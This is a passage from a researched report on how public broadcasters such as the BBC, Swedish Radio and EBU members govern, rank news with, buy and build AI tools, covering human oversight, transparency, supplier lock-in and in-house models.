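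The BBC seems to have had more formal ways of sharing knowledge, such as decision logs and regular demonstrations, while a technology journalist at de Volkskrant said there was no solid discussion of AI guidelines. But de Telegraaf's editorial and product teams attended suppliers' demonstrations together before choosing tools. Dodds and colleagues recommend this kind of collaboration, along with training and tests of whether a tool is journalistically acceptable. They call their findings exploratory, which is fair given that they spoke to only two people at RTL.

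Dutch research points to a problem with relying on senior staff to approve AI. Senior editors have the authority to stop a bad output, but they may know less about how the tool fails than the junior colleagues who use it every day. An editor at RTL described sitting in a management office considering what the newsroom should do about AI, while his journalists already understood the tools better from using them. A journalist with technical skills thought most editors had no idea what AI was.

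### The governance framework of January 2024

The BBC introduced a governance framework for all its uses of AI and algorithms in January 2024, a month after Cools finished his interviews. It set up working groups and committees to review particular uses. Interviewees who knew of the plan expected it to concentrate on the riskier uses and to bring the scattered approvals together. One said that everyone involved would fill in a questionnaire and receive mandatory training.

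The framework's main purpose was to clarify who was responsible. Staff also hoped it would turn broad principles into more specific instructions. Completing the questionnaire early enough could make teams think about explainability before they have a prototype. Mandatory training could help improve neglected internal communication, but committees cannot determine how much information a viewer wants.

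Cools concludes that the framework can serve as a model for other media organisations. His interviews cannot show this, because they record what staff hoped for before the framework took effect. A follow-up study could test whether a data scientist can now name the person responsible for a system, and whether an editor's objection to a recommendation leads to a change.

The division of labour looks clearer now. According to the Reuters Institute, James Fletcher's Responsible AI team covers the whole BBC and works on governance and risk, principles and policy, and evaluation and data science. Editorial Policy owns the editorial principles, and Fletcher's team has to make sure that AI does not undermine them. In 2023, interviewees had named both groups as possible owners of transparency.

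Thousands of BBC staff already make risky editorial decisions by themselves and consult a central team when they need support. Fletcher wants decisions about AI to work in much the same way, rather than have his team make them all. This is sensible for an organisation of the BBC's size, but it depends on staff recognising when they need help. An experienced producer knows that an allegation of fraud may require a lawyer, but may not realise that an apparently harmless AI summary needs similar attention.

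The trade magazine Broadcast reports in *Corporation places much-debated topic ahead of accuracy in refreshed guidelines* that the BBC's updated editorial guidelines require human oversight and editorial approval for any product that uses AI. The BBC also warns in the guidelines that biased algorithms or training data can lead to inaccuracies. Independent producers who want to use AI in a BBC programme must discuss it during commissioning, and a senior editorial figure must be accountable for its use.

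### Generative AI and the people who approve it

The BBC supervises generative AI separately. Broadcast's *Corporation AI leads lift the lid on soon-to-be-published guidance* describes a steering group of about ten people from different divisions, led by Rhodri Talfan Davies, then the BBC's director of nations. The group oversees generative AI in general and leaves individual uses to others. At the time of the article, the BBC barred staff from using generative AI to write news stories or do factual research, because it could produce biased or false information.

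After 18 months of internal tests, the BBC moved to public trials of two news tools in June 2025. According to NewscastStudio's *BBC begins public trials of two generative AI news-workflow tools* (2025), journalists using At a Glance, the summarising tool, had to use a single approved prompt and then review and edit every summary. The BBC had found that short bullet points were popular with younger people, and it wanted to learn whether the summaries helped readers.

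Style Assist uses a language model that the BBC trained itself. In the trial, it rewrote stories from the Local Democracy Reporting Service, which local news organisations provide with BBC funding. A senior journalist had to check each story for accuracy and clarity before publication. Teams in Wales and the east of England tried it first. The aim was to publish more of these stories without spending longer on them.

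Both tools rework text a journalist has already written, so they are fairly consistent with the earlier ban on generating news stories, and the reviewer can check their output against the original.

Style Assist's reviewer is in a harder position because the story's reporter works for another organisation. In the workflow NewscastStudio describes, the reporter's copy goes to the model and then to a senior journalist, but doesn't return to the reporter. The senior journalist can see that a phrase has changed, but she wasn't at the council meeting. If the new phrase subtly alters what a councillor promised, the reporter is most likely to notice, but may not see the change until after publication.

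Similar rules apply to other tools. The BBC has used AI to produce live text commentaries on sports matches, which journalists checked before they appeared in the BBC Sport app. It has also used AI to translate reporting faster in its language services, again with human checks. Talfan Davies said accuracy was improving but human oversight was still necessary because of the risk of error, according to the website of IBC, the broadcasting trade show.

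*AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way* (Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi, 2026) describes a BBC label that appears at the top of content, with a hexagon icon and the words "How we used AI". In Cools's grid, this is external transparency about production. Readers can see from the label that AI was involved, but they still depend on the BBC's ordinary complaints process if they think AI introduced a mistake.

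Human approval also takes time, which Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi call a "verification tax". Style Assist saves work only if a senior journalist can check a redraft much faster than someone could rewrite the story, which creates an incentive to check quickly. The former head of responsible AI at the Finnish public broadcaster YLE told the Reuters Institute that she worried about giving AI governance to already overloaded middle managers. Scroll, an Indian news site, has limited how much AI-assisted material its staff must review. The BBC should consider a similar limit if it expands these tools.

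Recommender systems do not fit a model in which a person approves each output. In April 2024 Peter Archer, who works on AI at the BBC, told Fortune (2024) that nothing the BBC was then doing was "automation without a human". This may be true of text that a journalist signs off, but nobody approves each list of programmes that iPlayer shows. People can approve the system, test samples and set rules for it, which gives them much looser control.

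The BBC also wants its recommendations to do more. Matt Brittin, a former Google executive who became director-general in 2026, gave evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in July. According to the uncorrected transcript, *BBC charter renewal* (2026), he said that iPlayer's recommendations were not as good as those of YouTube or Netflix. He blamed years of tight budgets, in which the BBC had protected programmes and channels at the expense of technology.

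Brittin wants a recommender system built around public service values. For example, it might suggest a science documentary to someone who came to watch a comedy, much as television schedules used to put demanding programmes next to popular ones. Collaborative filtering is simple to explain: people who watched this also watched that. But if editors have tuned the system to broaden people's viewing, the BBC would have to tell viewers in an honest "Why you're seeing this" notice that it wanted them to see the documentary.

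## Swedish Radio's news-ranking algorithm

Swedish Radio (Sveriges Radio, or SR) built public service values into the software that orders its news. It did this with a short rating form and some arithmetic, six years before Matt Brittin told a House of Lords committee that he wanted such values in the BBC's recommendations. An editor who dislikes the order of a list can trace it to particular answers on the form and change them.

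Olle Zachrison, then the broadcaster's head of digital news development, described the system in an article for the London School of Economics in September 2020, the month local newsrooms began to rely on it. Until then, editors had ordered the stories in every list by hand throughout the day. Swedish Radio had about 40 of these lists. One was national, 26 belonged to local stations, and the others covered subjects such as sport and science or carried news in languages such as Finnish, Arabic and English.

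### From a rating to a place in the list

Swedish Radio publishes its digital news as audio clips, typically one or two minutes long, which listeners must be able to follow without a presenter's introduction. When a reporter files a clip, an editor rates it before publication for magnitude, public service values and life span.

Magnitude is news value in the usual sense, and it has four grades. "Extraordinary" is for the story that dominates the day, "large" is for exclusives and events that concern many people, "standard" is for average news that is new and relevant, and "light" is for narrower stories and curiosities.

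The editor then considers six "SR values", the broadcaster's name for qualities it expects of public service journalism:

- The story comes from an area or community that Swedish Radio rarely covers.
- It includes the distinctive voices of the people concerned.
- The reporter was out on location.
- The reporting conveys strong emotions.
- The audio storytelling is compelling.
- The story arose from dialogue with listeners.

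Each story has a standard life span unless the editor changes it. A traffic report gets a short one because it soon becomes useless, while an investigation may get a long one. Zachrison told Hamburg Media School that the ratings are based on checklists, with questions such as whether the story affects many people and whether Swedish Radio is the first to report it.

Software turns the ratings into points and lists the clips from highest score to lowest. A clip's score begins to fall as soon as Swedish Radio publishes it, so newer stories can replace it without anyone moving it down.

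### A worked example

In Zachrison's example, a significant story with high SR values and a standard life span starts with 25 points, which would put it at the top of the website on a normal day. He does not say how fast the score falls, so the other numbers here are invented for illustration.

Suppose a story with a standard life span starts with 25 points and loses 4 points an hour. After three hours, it has 25 − (3 × 4) = 13 points. If the newsroom then publishes a story worth 15 points, the new story ranks above it.

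| | At publication | After 1 hour | After 2 hours | After 3 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First story, standard life span | 25 | 21 | 17 | 13 |
| First story, long life span | 25 | 23 | 21 | 19 |
| Fresh story | – | – | – | 15 |

An editor who wants the first story back on top has to decide which of its ratings was wrong. If it is an investigation that will still be relevant tomorrow, its life span was rated too short. Under the table's assumptions, a long life span halves the loss to 2 points an hour, which would leave the story with 19 points and keep it ahead. If the story has turned out to affect more people than the newsroom first thought, the editor should raise its magnitude instead. A grade worth 5 more points would bring it to 18.

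The example also shows how the rule weighs importance against freshness. Clips with the same life span lose the same fixed number of points each hour, so the gap between two of them stays constant once both are published. At 4 points an hour, a story can stay above one published three hours later only if it started more than 12 points ahead. Choosing the hourly rate is therefore an editorial decision that affects every list, although it looks like a technical setting.

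### Why editors can read the ranking

Swedish Radio's algorithm is a scoring rule in which people choose what counts and the software adds up the score. In a learned model, the software calculates from past data how much each factor matters. The BBC's recommender systems also depend on past viewing.

Torbjörn Rolandsson studied Swedish Radio for his doctoral dissertation, *Spellistejournalistik* ("Playlist journalism", 2023). He points out that most commercial media rely heavily on data about audience behaviour to automate their news lists, while Swedish Radio uses the classifications that editors enter in its content management system, the software they use to prepare and publish stories.

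This makes the ranking unusually easy to explain to staff. A local editor can explain a clip's position from its ratings and publication time. She doesn't need information from a supplier, because Swedish Radio created the algorithm itself, or an engineer to interpret a neural network. Even without knowing exactly how many points each grade earns, she can predict whether a change will move the clip up or down.

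However, the explanation only goes back as far as the editor's rating. A reporter can now see that the editor rated a hospital closure "standard" rather than "large", but still has to ask why. Zachrison told Hamburg Media School that this kind of judgement used to be stored in the editor's head, "or the gut", and that a digital newsroom needed to turn it into data.

According to Zachrison, editors discussed why an investigation that had taken months counted only as "standard", and whether more work could make it "large". Reporters can take part in a disagreement like this without technical knowledge, because it is about journalism.

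Editors can also override the order easily by adjusting an item's ratings and refreshing it, which Zachrison calls "tech-supported editing". This works well if a rating was wrong, but it is awkward if the editor has a reason that the form doesn't cover. For example, she may want two clips about the same court case to appear together. If changing the ratings is the only way to move a clip, she has to enter a rating she does not believe. The list will still look right to listeners, but the newsroom's record of its judgements will be slightly inaccurate.

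### Local ratings on a common scale

Swedish Radio had its local news desks rate stories. Zachrison argues that the journalists closest to a story are best placed to judge it, and that having them rate it should reduce the risk of metropolitan bias. For example, a desk in the far north can rate a road closure as "large" without asking Stockholm.

But he also wanted less variation between newsrooms. He told Hamburg Media School that 26 stations could not have completely different ideas about what makes a story important, and that the broadcaster needed a common model. These aims are partly compatible, since each local desk decides how to rate its clips but has to use the same grades and the same six values as every other desk.

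The desks rated most items "standard", which was not how the designers had hoped they would use the scale. Zachrison says this made it hard to produce a dynamic mix. If two clips have identical ratings, the newer one always ranks higher, so a list of almost entirely "standard" items is little more than a list of the latest news.

The editors may have been rating stories accurately, since Swedish Radio defined "standard" as average news and most news is presumably average. Accurate ratings can therefore be a poor basis for ranking, and asking editors to use the whole scale puts some pressure on them to exaggerate differences.

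The system nevertheless became established. Radio World, a trade publication, reported that the system won the EBU's Technology and Innovation Award and that the national news team also used its scores to find interesting stories from around the country. So a high local rating could help a story reach a national audience. By September 2024, 33 newsrooms producing 360 news clips a day were using the ratings, according to The Fix's *What can newsrooms learn from Swedish Radio AI strategy?* The broadcaster was also using PEACH, the EBU's recommender system.

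Zachrison told The Fix that, in an analysis of 32,600 clips, those that combined high news value with high SR values had 30 to 40 per cent higher listenership. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that public service values drive audiences away, but the values may not have caused the difference. Clips with high ratings also get better positions, and people tend to play what they see first. Comparing clips that had appeared in the same position would be a fairer test.

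### How the form changed reporting

The rating form affected much more than the order of the lists. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* (2026), an ethnography based on fieldwork at Swedish Radio from 2018 to 2023, describes how the broadcaster turned its duty to be distinctive into a set of categories for labelling news. Those categories favoured what the study calls radiophonic authenticity, meaning sound that conveys a particular place and someone's presence there.

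After the system came into use, reporters aimed for this quality, spending less time reporting from their desks and using sound more creatively. For instance, a reporter covering the end of a ferry service would have had a reason to record on the quay instead of phoning the ferry company.

Zachrison had already written in 2020 that the broadcaster's own evaluation found the system encouraged reporters to get out of the office more often, a result he was particularly proud of. The manager and the researchers agree on this, which makes the finding more convincing than either account alone.

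Zachrison emphasises the algorithm, presenting it as rewarding good journalism and prompting useful discussions. The 2026 study argues that the main effects on the organisation came from the classifications, which showed journalists what kinds of work the broadcaster valued, and not from the computer's sorting. If this is right, Swedish Radio could have kept the classification form, gone back to ordering its lists by hand, and still seen much of the same change.

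The six values partly determine whether the change was for the better. Three of them reward being on location, conveying emotion and telling a story well in sound. A reporter who spends a week reading a council's contracts may find something important but score nothing on all three. The magnitude rating can make up for this if the editor recognises the story's importance, and a long life span would also help. Still, over hundreds of clips, the form gives reporters a reason to prefer stories that make good audio.

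Rolandsson describes managers using the idea of a distracted digital listener to encourage journalists to make their clips shorter, more to the point and richer in appealing background sounds. He concludes that this often blurred the boundary between public service and commercial news work, although Swedish Radio had introduced the playlists partly to remain distinctive online. Even a ranking that doesn't use clicks can push journalists towards what managers think will hold an audience.

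### A system that also makes editors readable

For *Managing Public Service* (2022), Rolandsson, Widholm and Rahm-Skågeby observed the project and interviewed managers to examine how they used the ratings. Outwardly, the project was meant to automate the ordering of news, but managers also used it to generate data about the journalists' work. They saw these data as a form of capital that could teach them more about the organisation, make its activities easier to audit and standardise how people judged news across Swedish Radio.

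Managers had not planned these uses at the start, so a journalist who asked then what the ratings were for could have received an honest answer that later became incomplete. By September 2020, Zachrison openly listed a common rating system among the project's objectives, but he presented it as a way to make news products more reliable. *From algorithmic value to journalistic practice* also describes a data feedback loop that made continuous auditing and interventions by managers easier.

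Swedish Radio made its ranking readable by asking editors to record their judgements in fixed categories, which are easy to count and compare. This is a problem for the idea that intelligibility gives journalists agency, because it also makes their judgements easier for managers to monitor. If one station marks 60 per cent of its clips as reported on location and another marks 20 per cent, a manager can see the difference in seconds. Before editors recorded these judgements, she would have had to listen to hundreds of clips to find it.

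Everyone in the organisation can read the ratings, but what they can do with them depends on their role. A local editor can use them to move a clip up a list, while a manager may be able to use them to set targets, question a desk or change what the whole newsroom does. The ratings may therefore give both more agency, but increase the manager's by more than the editor's.

Zachrison's article presents the system as empowering local editors. In some respects it does, since they decide the ratings, can change them at any time and no longer spend hours moving stories up and down. But Zachrison wrote it as the manager responsible for digital news development, in the month the local rollout began. The two ethnographies followed the project for longer and had no product to promote, though the 2022 study relied on interviews with managers, so it is better evidence of what managers wanted from the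 data than of how reporters felt about producing them.

There is also a good case for auditing. Swedish Radio has a public duty to cover the whole country, so it should know if a station rarely reports from the villages in its area. The station's editor could also use the figures to show that she has too few reporters to send any out of the office. Much depends on whether local desks can see the comparisons and respond to them before managers act.

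Auditing can also distort the ratings. If managers judge a station by how often it reports on location, its editors have a reason to tick that box for a clip with ten seconds of street noise. The ratings then become less useful for ordering the news and for assessing the station. Sveriges Radio's *Public service-redovisning 2025* (2026), the broadcaster's annual account of how it has met its obligations, warns more generally against measures that create incentives at odds with its other duties, and notes that some values are hard to express in numbers.

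A less intelligible ranking system would not protect editors from this, because newsrooms that rank stories by clicks also collect figures on every story. Karlstad University's *When numbers govern the news* describes a doctoral thesis by Carina Tenor on the Swedish news industry, including Swedish Radio. Tenor compares managing journalists through metrics with New Public Management, the measurement-based approach that reshaped health care and education in the 1990s. Her research concerns newsroom metrics in general, so Swedish Radio's rating form added to a kind of management that was already common.

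Swedish Radio could keep the ranking readable and still limit the monitoring. For example, it could agree with its journalists that managers will see totals for a region but not for an individual editor, or that no one will set a target for any of the six values. They would need to revise the agreement whenever someone found a new use for the data, because the most important uses may not exist when they sign it.

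### What listeners can see and change

In Zachrison's accounts, editors rate stories on a form and the software uses the resulting score to order them, but listeners see only the order, not the ratings or the score. A listener who wonders why a story about a football club is above one about a hospital could learn from his published articles how the system works in general, but not whether an editor rated the football story "large" or whether it was just newer.

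In 2020 Swedish Radio had planned individual personalisation but not introduced it, so everyone who opened the same local list at the same time would see the same order. This gave listeners an advantage over iPlayer viewers, because they, researchers and rival journalists could compare what they saw and spot a neglected town or subject. Such outside checks become much harder once each person has a different list.

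Listeners have little influence over the ranking. They can choose another station's list, choose one in another language, or complain. Sveriges Radio reports that the review board at Sweden's media authority found against nine of its items in 2025. A complaint about a particular broadcast is much easier to state than one about a list that may have changed before the listener finishes writing. An editor could correct the order in a minute, but listeners have no direct way to ask the editor on duty.

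Zachrison wanted to give listeners more choice, such as adding more clips from a particular area or catching up on the most important news from a period they had missed. Both ideas depend on the editors' ratings. He also hoped to explore AI playlists based on listeners' past behaviour and interests. These would respect listeners' wish to remain anonymous and still offer them important or surprising news. Such playlists would be harder to explain because the order would depend on a listener's history as well as the editor's ratings.

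### People and AI in the news app since 2024

Swedish Radio now describes a large editorial operation around its app. Since 2024 it has had a desk for local digital news, with about 40 staff around the country working from 5 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day. A second desk, at the national news service Ekot, manages the app's start page around the clock and is responsible for how all of Swedish Radio's content appears to users.

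Swedish Radio may still use the rating system alongside these desks. In 2024, the year the local desk started, The Fix described journalists rating every news item, and editors can supervise some lists while software orders others. It is unclear how much of the order in the app still depends on the scores in 2026. The desks do show that people still had to decide how to present the news after Swedish Radio automated the local lists.

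Swedish Radio's newest AI feature, Nyhetssök ("news search"), is harder to explain than the ranking. Launched in 2025, it answers users' questions by summarising the broadcaster's journalism and giving references to the original items. Swedish Radio reports that Nyhetssök won a Prix Italia, an international broadcasting award, for digital innovation. The references let users check an answer against the journalism, which they could not do with the ranking. But while an editor can trace a badly placed clip to an entry on a form and correct the entry, she cannot do the same for a poor summary.

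### The European public service algorithm

Swedish Radio's idea has also spread to a European project, where a language model does the rating. In *Innovation in Digital News*, a 2024 EBU presentation, Jiménez and López Garrido describe a "public service algorithm" that came from a partnership between Swedish Radio and France Télévisions. The EBU intended it for all its members. Newsrooms use it within A European Perspective, an exchange where public broadcasters share and translate each other's stories.

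The exchange carries more than 3,000 stories a day from 22 organisations in 18 countries (Papadopoulos, 2026, in *Strengthening European Public Service Media*), too many for a small central team to rate by hand. Each newsroom could rate its own stories, as local desks do in Sweden, but editors in different countries might apply the scale very differently.

The algorithm gives each story a score from 0 to 5 on four values: in-depth analysis, diversity, relevance across borders and a forward-looking approach. "Diversity" means stories about under-reported communities that add new voices, a definition close to two of the SR values. "Forward-looking" stories show constructive approaches to problems. The language model receives a separate prompt for each value and writes its reasons before giving the score.

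In *Public Service Algorithm*, Mel and Noir (2025), who both work for the EBU, tested the method on 30 randomly chosen articles. They recruited 30 experienced editors, of whom 27 took part, and compared the editors' ratings with those of eight language models. The project first translated all the articles into English, which may have removed local or political nuances.

The editors' scores differed considerably, with one averaging 0.18 for diversity and another 3.2. Their combined scores were more reliable than this suggests. Mel and Noir measured this with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 when the editors' average scores reliably separate one article from another. It was 0.94 for in-depth analysis but 0.75 for a forward-looking approach, so the editors agreed much more about which articles were analytical than about which were forward-looking.

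The two best models, Qwen 72B and Mistral Nemo, each chose four of the five articles that the editors ranked highest. Mel and Noir give this overlap as 75 per cent, but four out of five is 80 per cent. The other six models chose only two or three, so a newsroom's choice of model could noticeably change what its editors see. The result is promising but far from conclusive, because with only 30 articles a single different choice matters a lot.

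The models also tended to score diversity lower than the editors did. Mel and Noir suggest that models may miss signs of diversity that the text does not state openly. This could be a serious fault, because the algorithm might overlook the communities that the diversity score is meant to help.

Editors can inspect the criteria and change the scores, according to YEP News' *The Public Service Algorithm (PSA)*, an explanation for readers of a news site that draws on the exchange. They can therefore override scores much as Swedish editors can. But a Swedish editor who asks why a clip got a high rating can speak to the person who rated it, while the European editor gets a paragraph from a language model. Even a plausible paragraph doesn't prove what determined the score. Mel and Noir acknowledge that the same prompt can produce different answers and that they could not examine biases in the models'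 training data.

YEP News tells its readers more about the ranking than Swedish Radio's app seems to tell its listeners. It explains the four values in plain language, says it is testing the algorithm to preselect stories for the page, and includes a feedback form with each article. *How YEP News Makes the Most of AI* also describes a separate model, trained on thousands of articles rated by journalism experts, for the site's collection of constructive news. The site therefore combines scores from a language model that follows written criteria with scores from a model that learned from examples.

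The EBU's 2024 presentation went further, with a plan to let audiences use the algorithm to filter news by their preferences. Jiménez and López Garrido also proposed a newsroom tool to help journalists make sure their stories included the project's objectives. In Sweden, this kind of influence on stories changed reporters' work more than the sorting did. A Swedish reporter who thinks a rating is unfair can argue with the duty editor who gave it. If a language model gives the rating, she will need an editor willing to overrule it, and the model's well-written reasons may make that editor more reluctant.

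## AI tools bought from technology companies

Swedish Radio could change its ranking rule at any time because it had written the rule itself. Public broadcasters buy or rent much of their other AI from companies whose staff control changes to those systems. A newsroom may notice a fault, understand it and agree on a remedy, but still have to wait for the supplier to act.

### How a broadcaster comes to depend on suppliers

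A single AI tool can involve several suppliers. The application a journalist uses to get a summary may come from one company, the language model from a second and the cloud computers that run the model from a third. According to Bourgeus and Komorowski (2026), in *Mapping Europe's AI Media Landscape*, the United States has 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and the European Union about 5 per cent. They list ARD and the BBC among the media organisations whose tools run on American commercial clouds.

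A broadcaster can also acquire AI without choosing to. The Council of Europe's *Guidelines on the Responsible Implementation of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Journalism* (2024) note that AI is now built into office software, search engines and smartphones. If an update adds a summarising button to the email program, nobody in the newsroom has tested it or compared it with alternatives. The guidelines therefore advise editorial staff to review which AI systems they already use.

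Technology companies also fund newsrooms. In a 2024 report for the Columbia Journalism Review, the researcher Felix Simon describes Google as the largest international funder of journalism projects and research among the platform companies. A grant can have an effect even without editorial conditions, because journalists who learn to use AI on one company's products will find those products the easiest to adopt later.

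Between July 2021 and September 2023, Simon interviewed 134 people at 35 news organisations in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany, along with 36 outside experts. The sample included the BBC, ZDF, ARD and several of ARD's regional members. He found news organisations using AI and computing services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft almost everywhere, for transcription, image recognition, article tagging and many other tasks.

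Interviewees said they could not match the technology companies' salaries, computing power or data. Larger organisations built more of their own tools, but Simon saw no significant difference between public and commercial organisations. Public funding alone did not make a broadcaster more independent of suppliers. Most of the interviews took place before generative AI spread through newsrooms, so they are better evidence of how the dependence began than of its extent today.

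### From one contract to a loss of control

Suppose a broadcaster licenses a language model to summarise its news. The supplier doesn't share the training data or its full test results, so the newsroom tries the model on 500 of its own articles and finds that the summaries often leave out qualifications. An editor writes a prompt that mostly fixes the problem. Engineers connect the model to the publishing software, and journalists get used to how it behaves.

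A year later, the supplier replaces the model. The new one may be better on average, but the old prompt may not work on it. The newsroom has to repeat its tests to find out, and it won't do that if nobody there knows about the change.

Switching suppliers becomes more expensive as a newsroom builds more of its work around a product, a problem known as lock-in. A German IT manager told Simon that changing providers was not like moving a box from A to B. Suppose a broadcaster pays its supplier €100,000 a year and a rival offers an equally good service for €80,000, but moving would cost €150,000 in engineering, testing and training. Over three years, that adds €50,000 a year to the rival's price, bringing it to €130,000. The current supplier could raise its fee by almost 30 per cent and still be cheaper.

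Simon argues that suppliers keep control through both the technology and the contract. They decide which settings a customer can adjust when they design the product, and what the customer may do with it when they write the terms. To adapt a model, a broadcaster therefore needs both a product that can be changed and a contract that permits the change.

Suppliers can also withdraw a product. Graphiq, an American company, supplied data-driven graphics to newsrooms including the Associated Press and the Los Angeles Times until Amazon bought it in 2017 and ended the service for publishers. Sudden price changes are a more common risk. Bourgeus and Komorowski cite a steep rise in the price of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, after its billing changed.

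Simon's interviewees were frustrated that they had to either trust these systems or test them by hand. A data journalist at a German broadcaster said that when he sent pictures to Google for analysis, he did not know what data the system was trained on or what biases it had, even though its answers could influence the story he told. A journalist can check the labels on ten pictures by eye, but checking thousands would defeat the purpose of using the tool.

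Sorrentino and colleagues see this as moving editorial authority out of the newsroom. They describe editorial authority as a combination of the right to decide what to publish, recognition as a reliable judge of what is true, and responsibility for the result. The German example shows how these can be divided between organizations. Google's labels could influence what the journalist thought the pictures showed, but his broadcaster would be responsible for the story.

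Their review also describes how the dependence can reinforce itself. News organisations already relied on platforms to reach their audiences, and now they rely on some of the same companies to produce the news, which makes those companies harder to challenge. When newsrooms use the tools, they can generate data that improves the suppliers' models, making the suppliers harder to replace. This depends on the contract, since a customer may be able to forbid the supplier from reusing its data.

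### A supplier that would not explain its tool

At the 2023 workshop that Cools held with BBC staff, participants described a tool supplied to the BBC by a large technology company that did not want to disclose how the tool worked. Cools does not name the company or the tool.

A member of the legal staff later told Cools how they had used their experience of proprietary systems and confidential information to help colleagues deal with the problem. Cools does not report any disclosure as a result, or say whether the BBC kept using the tool.

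BBC lawyers audited recommender systems from outside suppliers as well as the BBC's own. They can also tell colleagues which data they may enter into a supplier's tool, ask for more information or advise the BBC not to use the tool. But they cannot compel a company to reveal its methods unless a law or the contract gives the BBC that right, and the BBC is best placed to negotiate a contractual right before it signs.

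A confidentiality agreement is a common compromise, but it solves only part of the problem. It might let two lawyers and an engineer see how the tool works but forbid them to tell the editor who relies on it or the audience. The BBC knew that it was using AI, and it could complain to the company and presumably stop using the tool. But it could not find out why the tool produced its results, so it had little basis for requesting specific changes.

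### What purchasing terms can secure

A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, adopted the guidelines in November 2023. They treat choosing an AI system as an editorial decision and recommend that someone, typically the editor-in-chief, be clearly accountable for it. An annex contains a checklist for judging a supplier and the fairness of its contract.

Many of the questions on the checklist address the steps by which the imagined broadcaster lost control:

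- **Training and testing:** What data did the supplier use to train the system, can the customer review the data, and what problems did the supplier's tests uncover?
- **Intervention:** Can the customer adjust the system and its filters, and what skills would staff need to oversee it?
- **The customer's own material:** Will the supplier reuse the broadcaster's journalism, and will it delete the material if the broadcaster leaves?
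- **Continuity:** Does the supplier reserve the right to change or end the service at any time without agreement?
- **Liability and price:** Who pays if the system causes legal harm, and how might the price develop?

The answers can reveal a supplier's known faults and plans, though they won't explain a particular output. Good contract terms can also give the broadcaster some control over when it changes models. With 90 days' notice and continued access to the old model, the newsroom in the example could have tested its prompt on the replacement before readers saw the results, though it still could not have altered the model.

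At first, this mostly takes the time of lawyers, engineers and editors, but a supplier may charge more for better terms or refuse them. Under the guidelines, suppliers should give ample warning of changes and enough information for a risk assessment, because even small changes can greatly affect a newsroom's editorial autonomy. The guidelines are not binding, so suppliers have to follow this advice only if a contract or law requires it.

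The Council of Europe also wants governments to encourage regulators and industry bodies to publish standard contract clauses, which would help small newsrooms that cannot afford specialist lawyers. CNTI's *Newsroom Policies for AI in Journalism*, a review of research, found that newsrooms' AI policies rarely include purchasing guidelines, although some policies may have changed since researchers studied them.

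### Tests and logs

A broadcaster can test a model without the supplier's help. It can keep a fixed set of articles with known difficulties, such as medical findings that apply to only a few patients, and run them through every new version. Logging the prompt, the model version and the journalist's corrections then helps staff tell whether a fault began with a model update or with their own change to the prompt.

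According to the EBU's technology magazine *tech-i* (2026), ITV, a commercial British broadcaster with public service duties, has an AI Agent Hub that gives staff one interface for several approved models and records how staff use them. Staff can switch models without learning a new tool. This makes it easier to leave a supplier, although prompts written for one model may need more work on another.

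Tests and logs show a broadcaster what a system tends to do, so it can change the prompts, restrict a tool or choose another, but they don't show the training data or allow the broadcaster to correct the model. Testing and logging mainly take staff time, because editors have to decide what counts as a good answer and keep the test set up to date. Logs can also become a way to monitor individual journalists, just as the ratings at Swedish Radio became a way to monitor editors' judgements.

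### Running a model in-house

A broadcaster gains more control if it runs an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on its own computers. The developer cannot alter that copy or switch it off. The French company Mistral, for example, releases most of its models on terms that let customers adapt them and use them commercially.

Downloading a model's weights does not usually reveal its training data, and nobody can tell from the weights why the model wrote a particular summary. But engineers can keep a version unchanged, test it as often as they like and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the broadcaster's own examples. Bourgeus and Komorowski note that open models often perform less well than proprietary ones but could be much cheaper in the long run.

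Renting a suitable processor is estimated to cost roughly €2 to €4 an hour, and adapting a large model may take thousands or tens of thousands of processor-hours. A project of 10,000 hours would therefore cost €20,000 to €40,000, not counting storage, failed runs and engineers' pay. Eligible European projects can adapt models on the EU's shared supercomputers free of charge. Those machines are better suited to occasional training than to running a service that journalists can use at any hour, so many broadcasters would still need a commercial cloud to run the finished model.

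RTBF, the public broadcaster for French-speaking Belgium, runs AI at scale on its own processors. This reduces its exposure to a cloud company's prices and to foreign laws that might apply to its data. But RTBF must maintain the machines, and it still depends on the processors' manufacturer.

### Why the BBC is developing its own model

The BBC has chosen to build its own AI tools for some newsroom tasks. In March 2024 it was drawing up plans to train a model on its text archives, alone or with a partner, according to Reuters' *Britain's BBC considers building in-house AI model*. A spokesperson said only the BBC would have access to the model's output and that it was considering how to address potential bias in such models, according to Arab News' *Britain's BBC considers building in-house AI model*.

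"Building" an AI tool can mean training a model from scratch or adapting one that others created, which is far cheaper. A month later, Danijela Horak, head of AI research at the BBC's research department, told Fortune that her team had long been fine-tuning an open-source language model on BBC data. Staff were meanwhile trying ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, so the BBC was also exploring products it could buy.

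By October 2025 the BBC was developing its own fine-tuned model to rewrite stories, generate headlines, tag articles and write summaries. It said commercial models could be costly to use at scale and often fell short of BBC style.

Whether the BBC saves money by running its own model depends on how many tasks the model performs. For example, if the model cost £500,000 a year to maintain and 1p per task to run, and a supplier charged 5p per task, the BBC would save 4p on each task. It would break even at 12.5 million tasks a year (£500,000 ÷ £0.04), or about 34,000 a day. Rewriting local stories would not reach this figure, but tagging a large archive might. If the supplier's price fell to 2p, the break-even point would rise to 50 million tasks a year.

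The case for control depends less on price. If a journalist notices that the model regularly turns "may" into "will", BBC engineers can add corrected examples to the training data and test a new version. They choose when to introduce it and can return to the old one. A commercial customer can report the same fault, but the supplier decides whether to fix it. The BBC benefits from this control only if the journalist's complaint reaches the engineers, and it has had trouble establishing who is responsible for its AI systems.

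The BBC doesn't know everything about its fine-tuned model, because the original developer chose most of the training data. Any biases from the original training may survive fine-tuning. The BBC also takes on work that a supplier would otherwise do, such as fixing security problems and moving to a better base model when one appears.

The BBC says the trained model can also assess whether other AI systems' output meets the BBC's editorial standards. This could help the BBC check a supplier's product on thousands of texts. But a model trained to write like the BBC may assess style better than accuracy, so editors should compare its assessments with their own before relying on it.

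### Sharing the work through the EBU

Few broadcasters have a research department like the BBC's, but joint development lets them share the cost of building tools. France Télévisions and the engineering school Télécom SudParis created medIAenrich, which divides programmes into sequences and describes them using pictures and sound. The EBU reports that it works at a fraction of commercial costs and that other members will pay no licence fee. These claims come from a list of nominees for an EBU award, so they are hardly independent, and each member would still have to pay for computing and integration.

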